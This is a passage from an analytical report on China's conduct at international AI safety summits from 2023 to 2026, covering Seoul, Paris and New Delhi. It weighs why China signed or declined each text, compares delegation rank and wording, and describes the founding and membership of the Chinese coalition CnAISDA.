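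A reader who remembers that "China refused to sign in Seoul" may well be thinking of the September summit. AFP covered that summit in *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), a headline that overstated the agreement. The Blueprint is not binding, so it could not ban anything. It calls for human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, but it also covers much else, such as risk assessments and measures to build confidence between armed forces.

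India and Israel both signed the Ministerial Statement in May but attended the September summit without endorsing the Blueprint, as Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) reported. China was also among the about 30 governments that attended in September but didn't endorse the Blueprint.

Beijing did not explain its decision on that occasion either. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), Mao listed the principles the Chinese delegation had put forward, including "uphold multilateralism", but did not mention the Blueprint. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) complained that foreign media had "hyped" the missing endorsement, but gave no reason for it. Ma Shengkun, a deputy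 director general in the foreign ministry's arms control department, headed the delegation. His rank was well below Wu's at Bletchley.

Western observers tried to explain why China did not sign. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, told Fox News (2024) that China is always wary of international agreements it did not help design, and that it sees these efforts as attempts to limit its military edge. But China had endorsed the "call to action" at The Hague and the Bletchley declaration, both led by other countries, so the first claim cannot be a general rule. GZERO Media described a narrower pattern, in which China has signalled at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control but has avoided direct official statements on AI and nuclear weapons.

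The military motive is plausible for September but not for May. The ministers discussed government frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" frontier AI models, and signing would not have limited the Chinese armed forces.

### Why China did not sign the Ministerial Statement

*China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), a note from Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, reflected the mood at the time when it summarized Beijing's attitude as "I'll come to your party – but I won't have fun." Explanations for this reserve fall into four groups: China was not invited, it disliked the text, it prefers the UN, or it does not care enough about the risks.

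The lack of an invitation fully explains why China did not sign the Declaration and its annex. It cannot directly explain why China did not sign the Ministerial Statement, since China was at that session, but it may have mattered indirectly. The ministers wrote that they were building on priorities discussed on the first day, so by signing, China would have endorsed the follow-up to a conversation from which the hosts had left it out. Given its complaints about "exclusive groups", Beijing might have resented that. But 17 of the 27 countries that signed the Statement, including India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had not joined the leaders' Declaration either.

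An objection to the text fits the timing better. China signed the loosely worded Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul ministerial statement, which added thresholds, outside evaluation and joint work between institutes. China had no AI safety institute in May 2024. Its officials may have hesitated to promise cooperation among institutes when the leading ones were British and American, or to accept a standard of "credible" evaluation that others would define.

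Some evidence from China supports the opposite view. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety social enterprise, spoke in the ministers' session and called for more than the ministers were about to adopt. He wanted internationally agreed red lines, continuous testing by a network covering all the main centres of frontier AI, and prepared responses for when a model crosses a threshold. Scientists at a recent dialogue in Beijing had already agreed on red lines that included deception and autonomous replication, two of the dangers in the Ministerial Statement. Tse also told the ministers that a think tank and two laboratories with Chinese government backing were testing for problems such as cyberattacks. These organisations could have counted as "other relevant institutions" under the statement, so the lack of an official institute was not a real obstacle.

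Tse did not speak for the government. Zhipu's signature is perhaps better evidence of Beijing's view, because a Chinese company is unlikely to have made a public promise about risk thresholds at a foreign summit if it expected Beijing to disapprove. China also seems to have accepted the scientific side of the summit. Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Computer Weekly that the participating governments unanimously welcomed the interim version of Bengio's report on the science of AI safety. Any objection was therefore probably to what governments would do together about the risks, rather than to the description of them.

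### Does China simply prefer the United Nations?

China does favour the UN, where no host decides who is invited and developing countries, for which China likes to speak, are in the majority. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had called for discussions there about an international institution for AI. On 1 July 2024, less than six weeks after the Seoul summit, China introduced a General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, and the Assembly adopted it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reported that China put forward a capacity-building project for developing countries at the UN's Summit of the Future that autumn. The Asia Pacific Foundation, writing about the military summit, took the July resolution as a sign that China prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements that it sees as dominated by the West.

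However, this preference does not explain well why China's government signed nothing in Seoul, because it signed at other summits held outside the UN. It signed at Bletchley, and in February 2025 it signed the final statement of the Paris summit along with around 60 other countries, while the United States and Britain did not, according to RTHK (2025). China was also willing to deal with single governments. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which Concordia AI published a week before the Seoul summit, recorded a joint statement on AI governance with France and efforts to start a government dialogue with the United States.

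Later events weaken the explanation further. In July 2026 China founded its own intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) described it as running "alongside rather than within the UN track". China seems to want venues where it has a large say, and the UN is often one of them. This preference may have made the Seoul text less attractive, but it did not prevent China from signing.

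### Was the concern shallow?

In both summit series, sceptics can see a pattern of China accepting shared principles and dropping out when the text moved closer to action. In the military series, China endorsed a modest "call to action" in 2023 but not its successor, which officials described as "more action-oriented", according to Lee in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. In the civilian series, it signed the general text at Bletchley but not the more specific one in Seoul. The presence reading would predict this if the second text had a downside for China.

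But shallow concern alone does not explain the missing signature. A government that cared little about AI risk and a good deal about its image would have signed the Ministerial Statement, since the statement bound nobody and not signing set China apart from the other participants. The sceptical account works only if Beijing also disliked something in the text or the setting, and that would have put off a government worried about AI risk too. China's behaviour at home in the following months does not suggest indifference either. In September 2024 a Chinese standards body issued the first version of the national framework on AI safety, which gave substantial space to frontier risks. Publishing a framework is weak evidence of action, but it makes it hard to argue that China did not sign in Seoul because its leaders had lost interest in the subject.

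The most likely explanation for China not signing the Ministerial Statement is that it mildly objected to the provisions on thresholds, evaluation and joint work, and that the first day's snub and its hopes for the UN made that decision easier. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Chinese state media do not clarify the reason. *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration* (Yang, 2024), in China Daily, describes the leaders' Declaration neutrally and raises no objection, but it appeared before news of the ministers' agreement. A draft with Chinese amendments, or an account from someone who negotiated the text, would be stronger evidence than all of these inferences.

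The uncertainty about the offer also limits what the missing signature can show about sincerity. Under the invented numbers used earlier for the value of a signature, a sincere state declines a text with probability 0.1 and an insincere one with probability 0.2. Suppose an observer is 80% confident that the hosts offered China the Ministerial Statement. If they did not, China could not have signed whatever its motives. The probability of no signature is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28 for a sincere state and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36 for an insincere one. Starting from even odds, the probability that China is sincere falls to

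0.28 / (0.28 + 0.36) ≈ 44%,

compared with 33% if the observer were certain that China had turned the text down.

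## China signs the Paris and New Delhi statements, 2025 and 2026

China's government resumed signing at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and signed again in New Delhi a year later. It sent one of its most senior politicians to Paris, but only a vice minister with a small team to New Delhi. The texts had also changed, with little in either about the dangers that had brought governments together at Bletchley.

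### Zhang Guoqing goes to Paris

CSIS noted that Britain had capped attendance at its summit at 100 people, while France had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the Chinese delegation to France. He is a member of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the party, and he travelled as Xi's "special representative". Wu Zhaohui had no such title at Bletchley, according to *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

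China probably sent someone of Zhang's rank more because of its relations with France than because of AI. Xi had visited France in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, and China had said in a joint statement with France that it was willing to attend the French summit. When the foreign ministry announced Zhang's trip, its spokesperson presented it as carrying out what the two presidents had agreed. Zhang also met President Macron in Paris. According to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and reaffirmed France's "strategic autonomy". In French diplomacy, that phrase largely means not depending on the United States, a goal Beijing had good reason to encourage.

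If the engagement reading is right, China would send people with the authority to get summit decisions carried out at home. As a vice premier, Zhang certainly has that authority, but he oversees industry, information technology and workplace safety, and Geopolitechs found that he mostly treats AI as a way to modernise manufacturing. In the 16 months before the summit, he toured robot makers, car plants and AI companies in several provinces and urged them to bring AI into production.

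His speech had similar themes. According to Xinhua, Zhang wanted countries to develop AI for good, cooperate on innovation, spread the benefits and improve global governance. He also invited developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. He said China would work with others to "promote development, safeguard security". "Security" is presumably a translation of anquan here too. Xinhua's report contains nothing about frontier models or loss of control.

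Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events, described the government delegation as "quite low-key" for its rank. At one of those events, Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA, which was the Chinese news that most interested people worried about AI risk.

### Washington and London refuse

The summit's main text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy that lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. Other counts go as high as 61. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons.

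CSIS reported that Washington disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections had little to do with safety. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported that he also warned, without naming China, that buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

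Britain's official reason was close to the opposite, that the statement did too little. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the text, but that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security.

Some observers doubted Britain's explanation for not signing the Paris statement. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data wondered whether Britain was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Downing Street denied that the decision was about the United States.

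### What the Paris statement has on safety

The Paris statement contains very little about safety. The signatories want AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities, and they list safety as one of many questions for "global reflection", alongside gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. In one short paragraph on trust and safety, they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments launched there, and promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity" and working on transparency.

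That promise contains the only use of the word "risk" or "risks" in the text. The Bletchley Declaration uses them 18 times, counting "risk-based". The Paris signatories do not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm, loss of control, biotechnology or cyberattack. The only danger they single out is misinformation, which was a side issue at Bletchley.

France appears to have been responsible for dropping frontier risks from the Paris statement. CSIS wrote that Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity rather than risk management, and France announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments at the event. There is no sign that China asked for the risks to be removed or tried to keep them in.

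People who worry about those risks were dismayed. The Future of Life Institute called on countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on "the safety commitments of previous summits".

### Did signing without Washington show commitment?

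Some observers took the signature as a good sign about China. Hallam wrote that it had surprised some of them, and *AI summit in Paris* (2025), from the German news service Table.Media, carried the headline "China shows signs of cooperation". The reasoning is that a government that signs a common text its rival has refused gives up some freedom that the rival keeps, so its signature should count for more than one on a text that everybody signs.

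This argument is weak because the text did not limit what China could do with AI. Washington's reported complaints were about multilateralism and diversity, so the contrast mainly shows that Beijing is more comfortable with the language of the United Nations than the Trump administration is, which was already known before the summit.

A government very worried about catastrophic risk might even have had a reason to refuse to sign, as Britain said it did. In the invented example used earlier, a sincere state signs a declaration with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.8. If the weakness of the Paris text made a sincere state twice as likely to decline, its chance of signing would also fall to 0.8. An observer who began at even odds would then stay there, because the signature would not be evidence of sincerity or insincerity. Counting the signature against China would be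 unfair, since Canada and Japan also signed and both have AI safety institutes.

China gained from the American refusal. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported Zhang's call for a shared future alongside Vance's refusal to sign. Cao (2025) argued in the China Daily article *China pursues AI to benefit all* that the absence of the United States gave Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative "greater relevance". According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation believed that Washington had long tried to isolate China by drawing Europe into its camp, and Vance's attack on European regulation shocked some Chinese attendees. Some speculated about closer cooperation between China and the EU, though most remained sceptical.

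China said in May 2024 that it was willing to attend the Paris summit. Joe Biden was still president then, and an American refusal to sign the statement looked unlikely, so China did not go to Paris to take advantage of one.

### Did the text suit Beijing?

Sceptics say the Paris statement, which centred on inclusion and development, required no concessions from China and repeated what its diplomats were already saying. They are mostly right. The signatories want to help developing countries build AI capacity, the subject of a resolution that China had taken through the UN General Assembly the previous July. They also favour open AI models, and China had already called for open-source access in the Initiative. Four days before the signing, the Chinese foreign ministry named two hopes for the summit: progress on the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and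 foreign participation in the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai. The statement bases its promises on a UN dialogue and a scientific panel on the compact, and its closing paragraph lists WAIC among the "next AI milestones".

The mention of WAIC was a small gain for China because nearly 60 governments, including most of America's allies, signed a statement that they looked forward to a conference backed by the Chinese state.

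"Nothing" is a slight exaggeration. The signatories call for AI that is "human rights based", and they acknowledge the work of the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, to which China does not belong. The acknowledgement is part of a long list that starts with the UN, and it is weaker than the support the leaders in Seoul gave the Hiroshima code. Still, Beijing evidently accepts a polite reference to a group that excludes it. It also commended the Seoul summit as "essential" to cooperation on AI safety, nine months after leaving that summit without signing anything. This fits the view that China's difficulty in Seoul was with what governments would have to do together, because praising the summit afterwards committed it to none of that.

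A government can also be sincere when it signs a text that suits it. China can want help for poor countries, a bigger audience for WAIC and protection from runaway AI all at once, but signing the Paris statement could not show whether it wanted the last of these.

### "All but absent" in New Delhi

India held the next summit from 16 February 2026. Perrigo (2026) wrote in the TIME article *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that China was "all but absent". The next day the organisers published the New Delhi Declaration, with China among its endorsers.

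Perrigo's phrase is too strong, given the official record. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led a delegation and spoke at the plenary on 19 February, according to I-AIIG (2026), a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing that took part. Officials from the foreign ministry and the embassy also attended, and Chen met representatives of other governments. Liang Zheng, the institute's vice dean, had served on the working group for resilience, innovation and efficiency, joined several rounds of preparatory talks and submitted detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents. His colleague Wang Jingyu attended a side event on the science of frontier AI safety, co-hosted by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

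But China was much less visible in New Delhi than in Paris. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American AI policy think tank IAPS, found that China sent a smaller delegation, made fewer announcements and gave fewer speeches, which mostly repeated old positions. Chen presented Xi's Initiative again and praised open-source AI. He acknowledged that AI brings "risks and challenges", but I-AIIG's account gives no details of them. CGTN (2026) presented the Initiative as a "multi-polar" model of governance. Nobody launched anything comparable to CnAISDA. The Chinese product that attracted the most notice may have been a robot dog that an Indian university had passed off as its own work. The organisers evicted the university from the exhibition.

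### A declaration without the word "risk"

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 92 endorsers of the New Delhi statement: 90 countries, the European Union and a UN fund for agriculture. There were 88 on the day of publication. The list includes China, the United States and Britain, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

Governments so hostile to one another can agree on a text only if it asks for almost nothing. The New Delhi statement contains the word "voluntary" ten times, never uses "risk" or "safety", and does not cover frontier AI. One sentence in its "Secure and Trusted AI" section reads like a weaker version of the Bletchley Declaration. At Bletchley in 2023, the governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of how to address them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding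 of "the potential security aspects remains important".

The wording also seems to accommodate Washington. The declaration contains neither "inclusive" nor "human-centric", although Fortune described it as built around inclusive, human-centric AI. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), from the advisory firm DGA Group, noted that the declaration omitted "inclusivity" and that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" had become the Trusted AI Commons. Inclusivity was one of the things the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris.

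The American endorsement of the New Delhi declaration shows how little the signatures mean. On 20 February Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," but his government still endorsed the declaration. Britain endorsed it too. Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 because of its treatment of global governance and national security, and the New Delhi text is no clearer on the first and no better on the second. If a government that holds Kratsios's position can endorse the New Delhi text, China's endorsement cannot be evidence that China holds a different position.

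### Why China kept a low profile

The exclusion explanation fails because India formally invited China, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* reported. India's embassy in Beijing also contacted the Chinese side to arrange visas, according to IANS's *China likely to send delegation to India's AI Summit amid improving ties*.

Rivalry with India is the most obvious explanation for the limited Chinese presence. Perrigo called China India's "strategic adversary", and DGA Group read the low turnout as a sign of intensifying competition over AI. The American role at the summit would also have made it an awkward event for a Chinese vice premier. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains meant to counter China, that week, and NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*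 reported that Washington planned to send the under secretary whose office runs its export controls.

On the other hand, relations between China and India were improving. Prime Minister Modi had visited China the previous August, and India's consul general in Shanghai took the Chinese delegation as a sign of "growing positive momentum", according to NDTV. Chinese commentators do not seem to have felt threatened. ThePrint reported that they saw the summit as an Indian bid for a visible place in the AI race, and IAPS noted that they expected weak regulation, energy shortages and a lack of top researchers to keep India from competing directly. A hostile China could have stayed away or withheld its endorsement. Rivalry might explain why Beijing made no special effort for India, but little else.

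The Lunar New Year is a better explanation. It fell on 17 February, the second day of the New Delhi summit, when China was on holiday. In 2025 the holiday had ended about a week before the Paris summit. Scholars, company staff and mid-ranking officials would have had to miss the main family occasion of the year to attend in New Delhi, which is enough to account for the small delegation and few side events. The holiday is a less convincing explanation for the delegation's rank, since the government could have sent a vice premier if it had badly wanted one there.

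That leaves the possibility that China was moving its effort elsewhere. Chen used his speech to promote the next WAIC. DigiChina's *Forum* recorded that Xi gave the keynote there in July 2026, and Asia Times reported that 29 countries had signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) a day earlier. Beijing cares more about these events than about a summit in India. But the foreign ministry had also promoted WAIC before Paris, so promoting its own conference does not stop China from sending a senior figure to another country's summit. IAPS also observed that Chen did not mention WAICO in New Delhi, although China had announced the plan for it the previous summer. That omission would be strange if he had come to draw governments away to Shanghai.

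A vice minister may also be China's normal level of representation. Wu, who led the delegation to Bletchley, was a vice minister too. Chen also spoke for China at a UN meeting on AI capacity-building in New York in May 2026, as China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026) reported, and China says it prefers the UN as a venue. On this reading, Paris looks like the exception, and the New Year holiday and the lack of any special reason to please the host explain most of what was missing in New Delhi. The Geneva summit in June 2027 will be a fair test, because it has a neutral host and does not clash with the holiday. If China again sends a vice minister and a handful of experts, the case for a lasting shift to other venues will be stronger.

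### Comparing rank, text and signature

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of China's delegation | Vice minister | Vice premier, as Xi's representative | Vice minister |
| China | Signed | Signed | Endorsed |
| United States and Britain | Signed | Refused | Endorsed |
| Frontier AI in the text | A central subject | Absent | Absent |
| Worst harm in the text | "serious, even catastrophic" | Damage to information integrity | None |
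| Uses of "risk" or "risks" | 18 | 1 | 0 |

China signed with and without the United States, and whether the subject was catastrophic risk or reskilling, so its decision to sign cannot have depended on the subject. The only summit in the series where it did not sign was Seoul, where ministers came closest to asking governments to do something.

The rank of the delegates varies more, but it does not follow the safety content of the statements. China sent a vice minister when it accepted the most serious description of AI risk, and a vice premier, Zhang, for a statement that hardly mentions risk. Relations with the host seem to matter a good deal, for other governments as well as China. The United States sent its vice president to Paris and a White House science adviser to New Delhi. Britain sent its deputy prime minister to New Delhi after signing a trade deal with India, and UKTN's *Deputy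 prime minister and AI minister lead UK delegation* (2026) said he was expected to build on the economic partnership. Zhang's trip is therefore weak evidence of how worried Beijing was.

Delegations also do little of the drafting at the summit itself. A revised version of the New Delhi text, which the Council of the EU circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dates from 10 February and is almost identical to the final one. Any influence China had on the text came before Chen left Beijing, through people like Liang in the preparatory talks. A small delegation is therefore poor evidence that China took no interest in the text.

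An outsider can learn more from the texts than from the other two, but mainly about the host and what all its guests could tolerate. They would reveal something about China only if one knew who asked for which words. For example, if a Chinese negotiator had wanted "safety" removed from the name "AI Safety Commons", that would be strong evidence against the engagement reading. The United States is more likely to have asked for the change, since it had already removed the word from the name of its own institute, but no public record shows who did.

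## China launches its counterpart to an AI safety institute, February 2025

On 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, a coalition of eight Chinese institutions called CnAISDA introduced itself at a side event as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It has well-known members but, as far as outsiders can tell, no staff or money of its own. A working institute needs both every year, so supporting one would probably reveal more about Beijing's intentions than signing another summit statement.

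### From worried scientists to rival bids

Singer and colleagues published the first comprehensive account of CnAISDA in June 2025, after interviewing dozens of people and reading hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They trace CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about catastrophic risk in the late 2010s. This concern entered official policy in 2021, when the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. But China's regulations over the next two years were mostly meant to keep politically unwelcome content from the public.

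Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley, giving these scientists a model to copy. Singer and colleagues found no sign of a Chinese equivalent until the June 2024 annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk, was on a panel there, and several Chinese panellists responded to his comments with enthusiasm for an institute of their own.

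The following month the party leadership held its Third Plenum, which set economic and social policy for the next five years. Its decision called for a system to oversee AI anquan. An official explainer listed risks to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", which have little to do with catastrophic risk. A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models controllable. According to AI Frontiers, many observers took the plenum's wording as a hint that China would soon have a domestic institute to test frontier models.

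Rumours spread over the next few months, and several groups seemed to be bidding for the role. According to DigiChina, a Shanghai body for AI safety and governance started work in July 2024, and a similarly named institute in Beijing, known as Beijing-AISI, followed in September. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, an analysis of planned US-China talks on AI, dates the Beijing institute to February 2025. Beijing-AISI serves the city much as a national institute would serve a country, but it has wider ambitions. In its self-description on the website of Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University, it promises to work with institutions across China and to amplify "China's voice".

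Zeng Yi, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, is a scientist who leads Beijing-AISI. In June 2024 he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In a speech at the United Nations that September, he showed a slide describing a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly analogous to an AI safety institute. The network's name is a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA now uses. The Internet Archive captured a website that same month with the same Chinese name and no mention of any person or organisation behind it. Someone had apparently settled on the name, and perhaps on the idea of a network, five months before the launch.

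It is unclear what delayed the announcement. In late October and early November, policy experts in Beijing observed that China still had no official institute. The international network of institutes then held its first meeting, in San Francisco, without a Chinese member. Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* appeared that week. They had already written *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an IAPS guide to the existing Chinese bodies that a foreign institute might deal with. For international cooperation, the guide pointed to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which helped organise CnAISDA's launch a few months later.

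In early February 2025, the official list of side events for the Paris summit included one by "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". DigiChina found the organization's website a few days before the event. It was only in English, and many of its links did not work.

### The eight members

| Institution | What it is |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Beijing university that supplies CnAISDA's address and telephone number |
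| Peking University | Beijing university |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute where Zeng Yi is a professor |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed laboratory |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | State-backed laboratory under Zhou Bowen |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed research institute under Andrew Yao |
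| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry that also tests AI systems |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research and service body under the industry ministry |

Neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai body is on the list. Zeng joined through his post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the contest seems to have ended with most of the important people included but not the new organisations.

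Unlike the coalition's other members, CCID has little connection to AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggested that it might provide office support to the coalition, as it does for those industry bodies. They also wondered whether it was included to speak for industrial development, so that the coalition would not consist only of people worried about safety. No public document shows which explanation, if either, is correct.

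### Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng

CnAISDA has not named a director. At launch, its website listed ten "experts" without giving their roles. Four people feature most prominently in accounts of its founding, and all had government connections and a record of warning publicly about AI.

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter of praise. He is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have jointly warned of existential risks. He has given similar warnings in China, telling a Shanghai audience in July 2024 that AI could become a new species far more powerful than people, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

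Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, is the policy expert. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the advisory body that published the 2021 norms on human control. He also co-wrote a 2024 article in the journal Science that warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems.

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, has been CnAISDA's main public advocate, although its website did not mention her when Singer and colleagues checked. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. She presented CnAISDA to foreigners as China's version of an AI safety institute at a separate event in Paris and in a newspaper article. In the article she also defended open-source AI, which many of China's leading developers release. Yoshua Bengio has warned that openly releasing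 ever more powerful models could end in catastrophe. In a direct reply to him, Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find problems.

Zeng is the most outspoken of the four about extinction, which he has raised in a briefing to the UN Security Council. Inside China he sits on a national committee that helps to shape AI governance. MIRI, which counts CnAISDA among its encouraging signs from China, noted that he also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. (MIRI dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months too late.)

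### A coalition that does not test models

CnAISDA does not evaluate AI systems itself, though several of its members do. It exists mainly to talk to foreign institutes on China's behalf and, to a lesser extent, to advise the government. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, and AI Frontiers reported the same in October. The British institute, by contrast, had a founding budget of about £50 million a year, which let it hire its own testers.

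CnAISDA is structured like the Canadian and French institutes, but its concerns are closer to those of the first British and American ones. Its launch document gave catastrophic risk a prominent place, whereas France's announcement had left out loss of control. However, the Chinese coalition lacks the means to investigate these risks itself.

A coalition also saved the government from choosing among the rival bidders. Singer and colleagues thought this gave the party flexibility, because it could promote several respected groups without giving any of them power over AI companies. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* was harsher, calling CnAISDA a loose network with no secretariat or executive body and doubting that it counted as an organisation at all. It took the arrangement to show that nobody leads China's safety research community, and that the government was either undecided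 or content with things as they were.

These two accounts differ less than they seem to, since both describe a government that postponed deciding who should test frontier models. Flexibility is a good reason to delay for a year or two, but it becomes a weaker one as time passes.

### Who backs it?

CnAISDA claimed government support from the start. Fu and I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) both stated that it was established with such support, but no official confirmed this in public for five months. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, which covered the launch, described public endorsement as still "pending", although Chinese state media had reported the event extensively.

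On 26 July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), told a conference session in Shanghai that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* identified this as the first public confirmation by an official. The NDRC is China's economic planning agency and has gained influence over AI policy. Singer and colleagues had guessed a month earlier that the NDRC might be CnAISDA's sponsor. Huo's appearance is consistent with that guess but doesn't prove it.

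Huo did not say what the support was, and it could have been permission to represent China abroad without any funding. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* called CnAISDA "semi-governmental", which is about right. Several members belong to ministries and the state supervises all of them, but nothing indicates that the coalition is a government office with legal powers.

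### Safety first in English, development first in Chinese

The English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development before safety and describes the body as a research network. Singer and colleagues suggested that the English order stresses safety for foreign readers, while the Chinese order keeps development first for domestic ones. They also suggested that the founders may have chosen "association" rather than "network" to avoid confusion with the international network of institutes, which China had not joined.

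The explanation of the word order is plausible, but the founders have not used one order consistently in English. I-AIIG's English report on the launch uses the safety-first name in one place and "China AI Development and Safety Association" in others, including the headline. I-AIIG put development first again in a March 2026 English notice about visitors from the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that works on international cooperation. Founders trying to mislead foreigners with the name would probably have been more consistent. The Chinese order also follows the party's standard pairing of development with anquan, so any Chinese body with this remit might have used it.

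CnAISDA still had no Chinese-language website by October 2025, which is a better clue to its intended audience. An organisation that planned to set rules for Chinese developers, or to advise them, would have needed one early on.

### The launch in Paris

I-AIIG reported that more than 60 experts attended the launch and over 140,000 viewers watched online. Xue, who chaired the launch, said that CnAISDA would help implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and represent China in dialogue with AI safety institutes around the world.

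Much of the day was about the benefits of AI. Yao spoke of "risks and challenges" but also praised DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had shaken financial markets the month before. The director of an industry ministry laboratory described uses of AI in farming, business and medicine. The bluntest statements about loss of control in I-AIIG's summary came from two foreign guests. Tegmark wanted powerful systems to pass safety tests before release, as medicines do. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that managing extreme risks depends on coordination among the countries with the most advanced technology, and that a global network of safety institutes would be key to this.

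At the event, CnAISDA also shared a document containing six proposals for international cooperation. I-AIIG's report on the launch does not mention the document, but Singer and colleagues reproduced it in English and Chinese.

- The UN should be the central forum for governing AI safety, with the national institutes leading discussion of common risks and sharing good practice. Together they should keep the world informed about the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading.
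- Countries should work together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime.
- Scientists and governments should reach a consensus on the dangers and on red lines, with "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence.
- Research institutions, companies and governments should share information about safety standards and rules.
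- Governments should support international research networks and expert panels that identify and assess risks.
- Countries that lead in AI should help others to build up their own capacity, including shared platforms for safety testing.

The third proposal is notable because China's government had not signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which included a plan for risk thresholds. Nine months later, a coalition that claimed the government's support was asking for thresholds. Beijing may have objected to the forum rather than to thresholds, since CnAISDA's proposals put the UN at the centre. Alternatively, the scholars may have had more freedom than the ministry's delegates.

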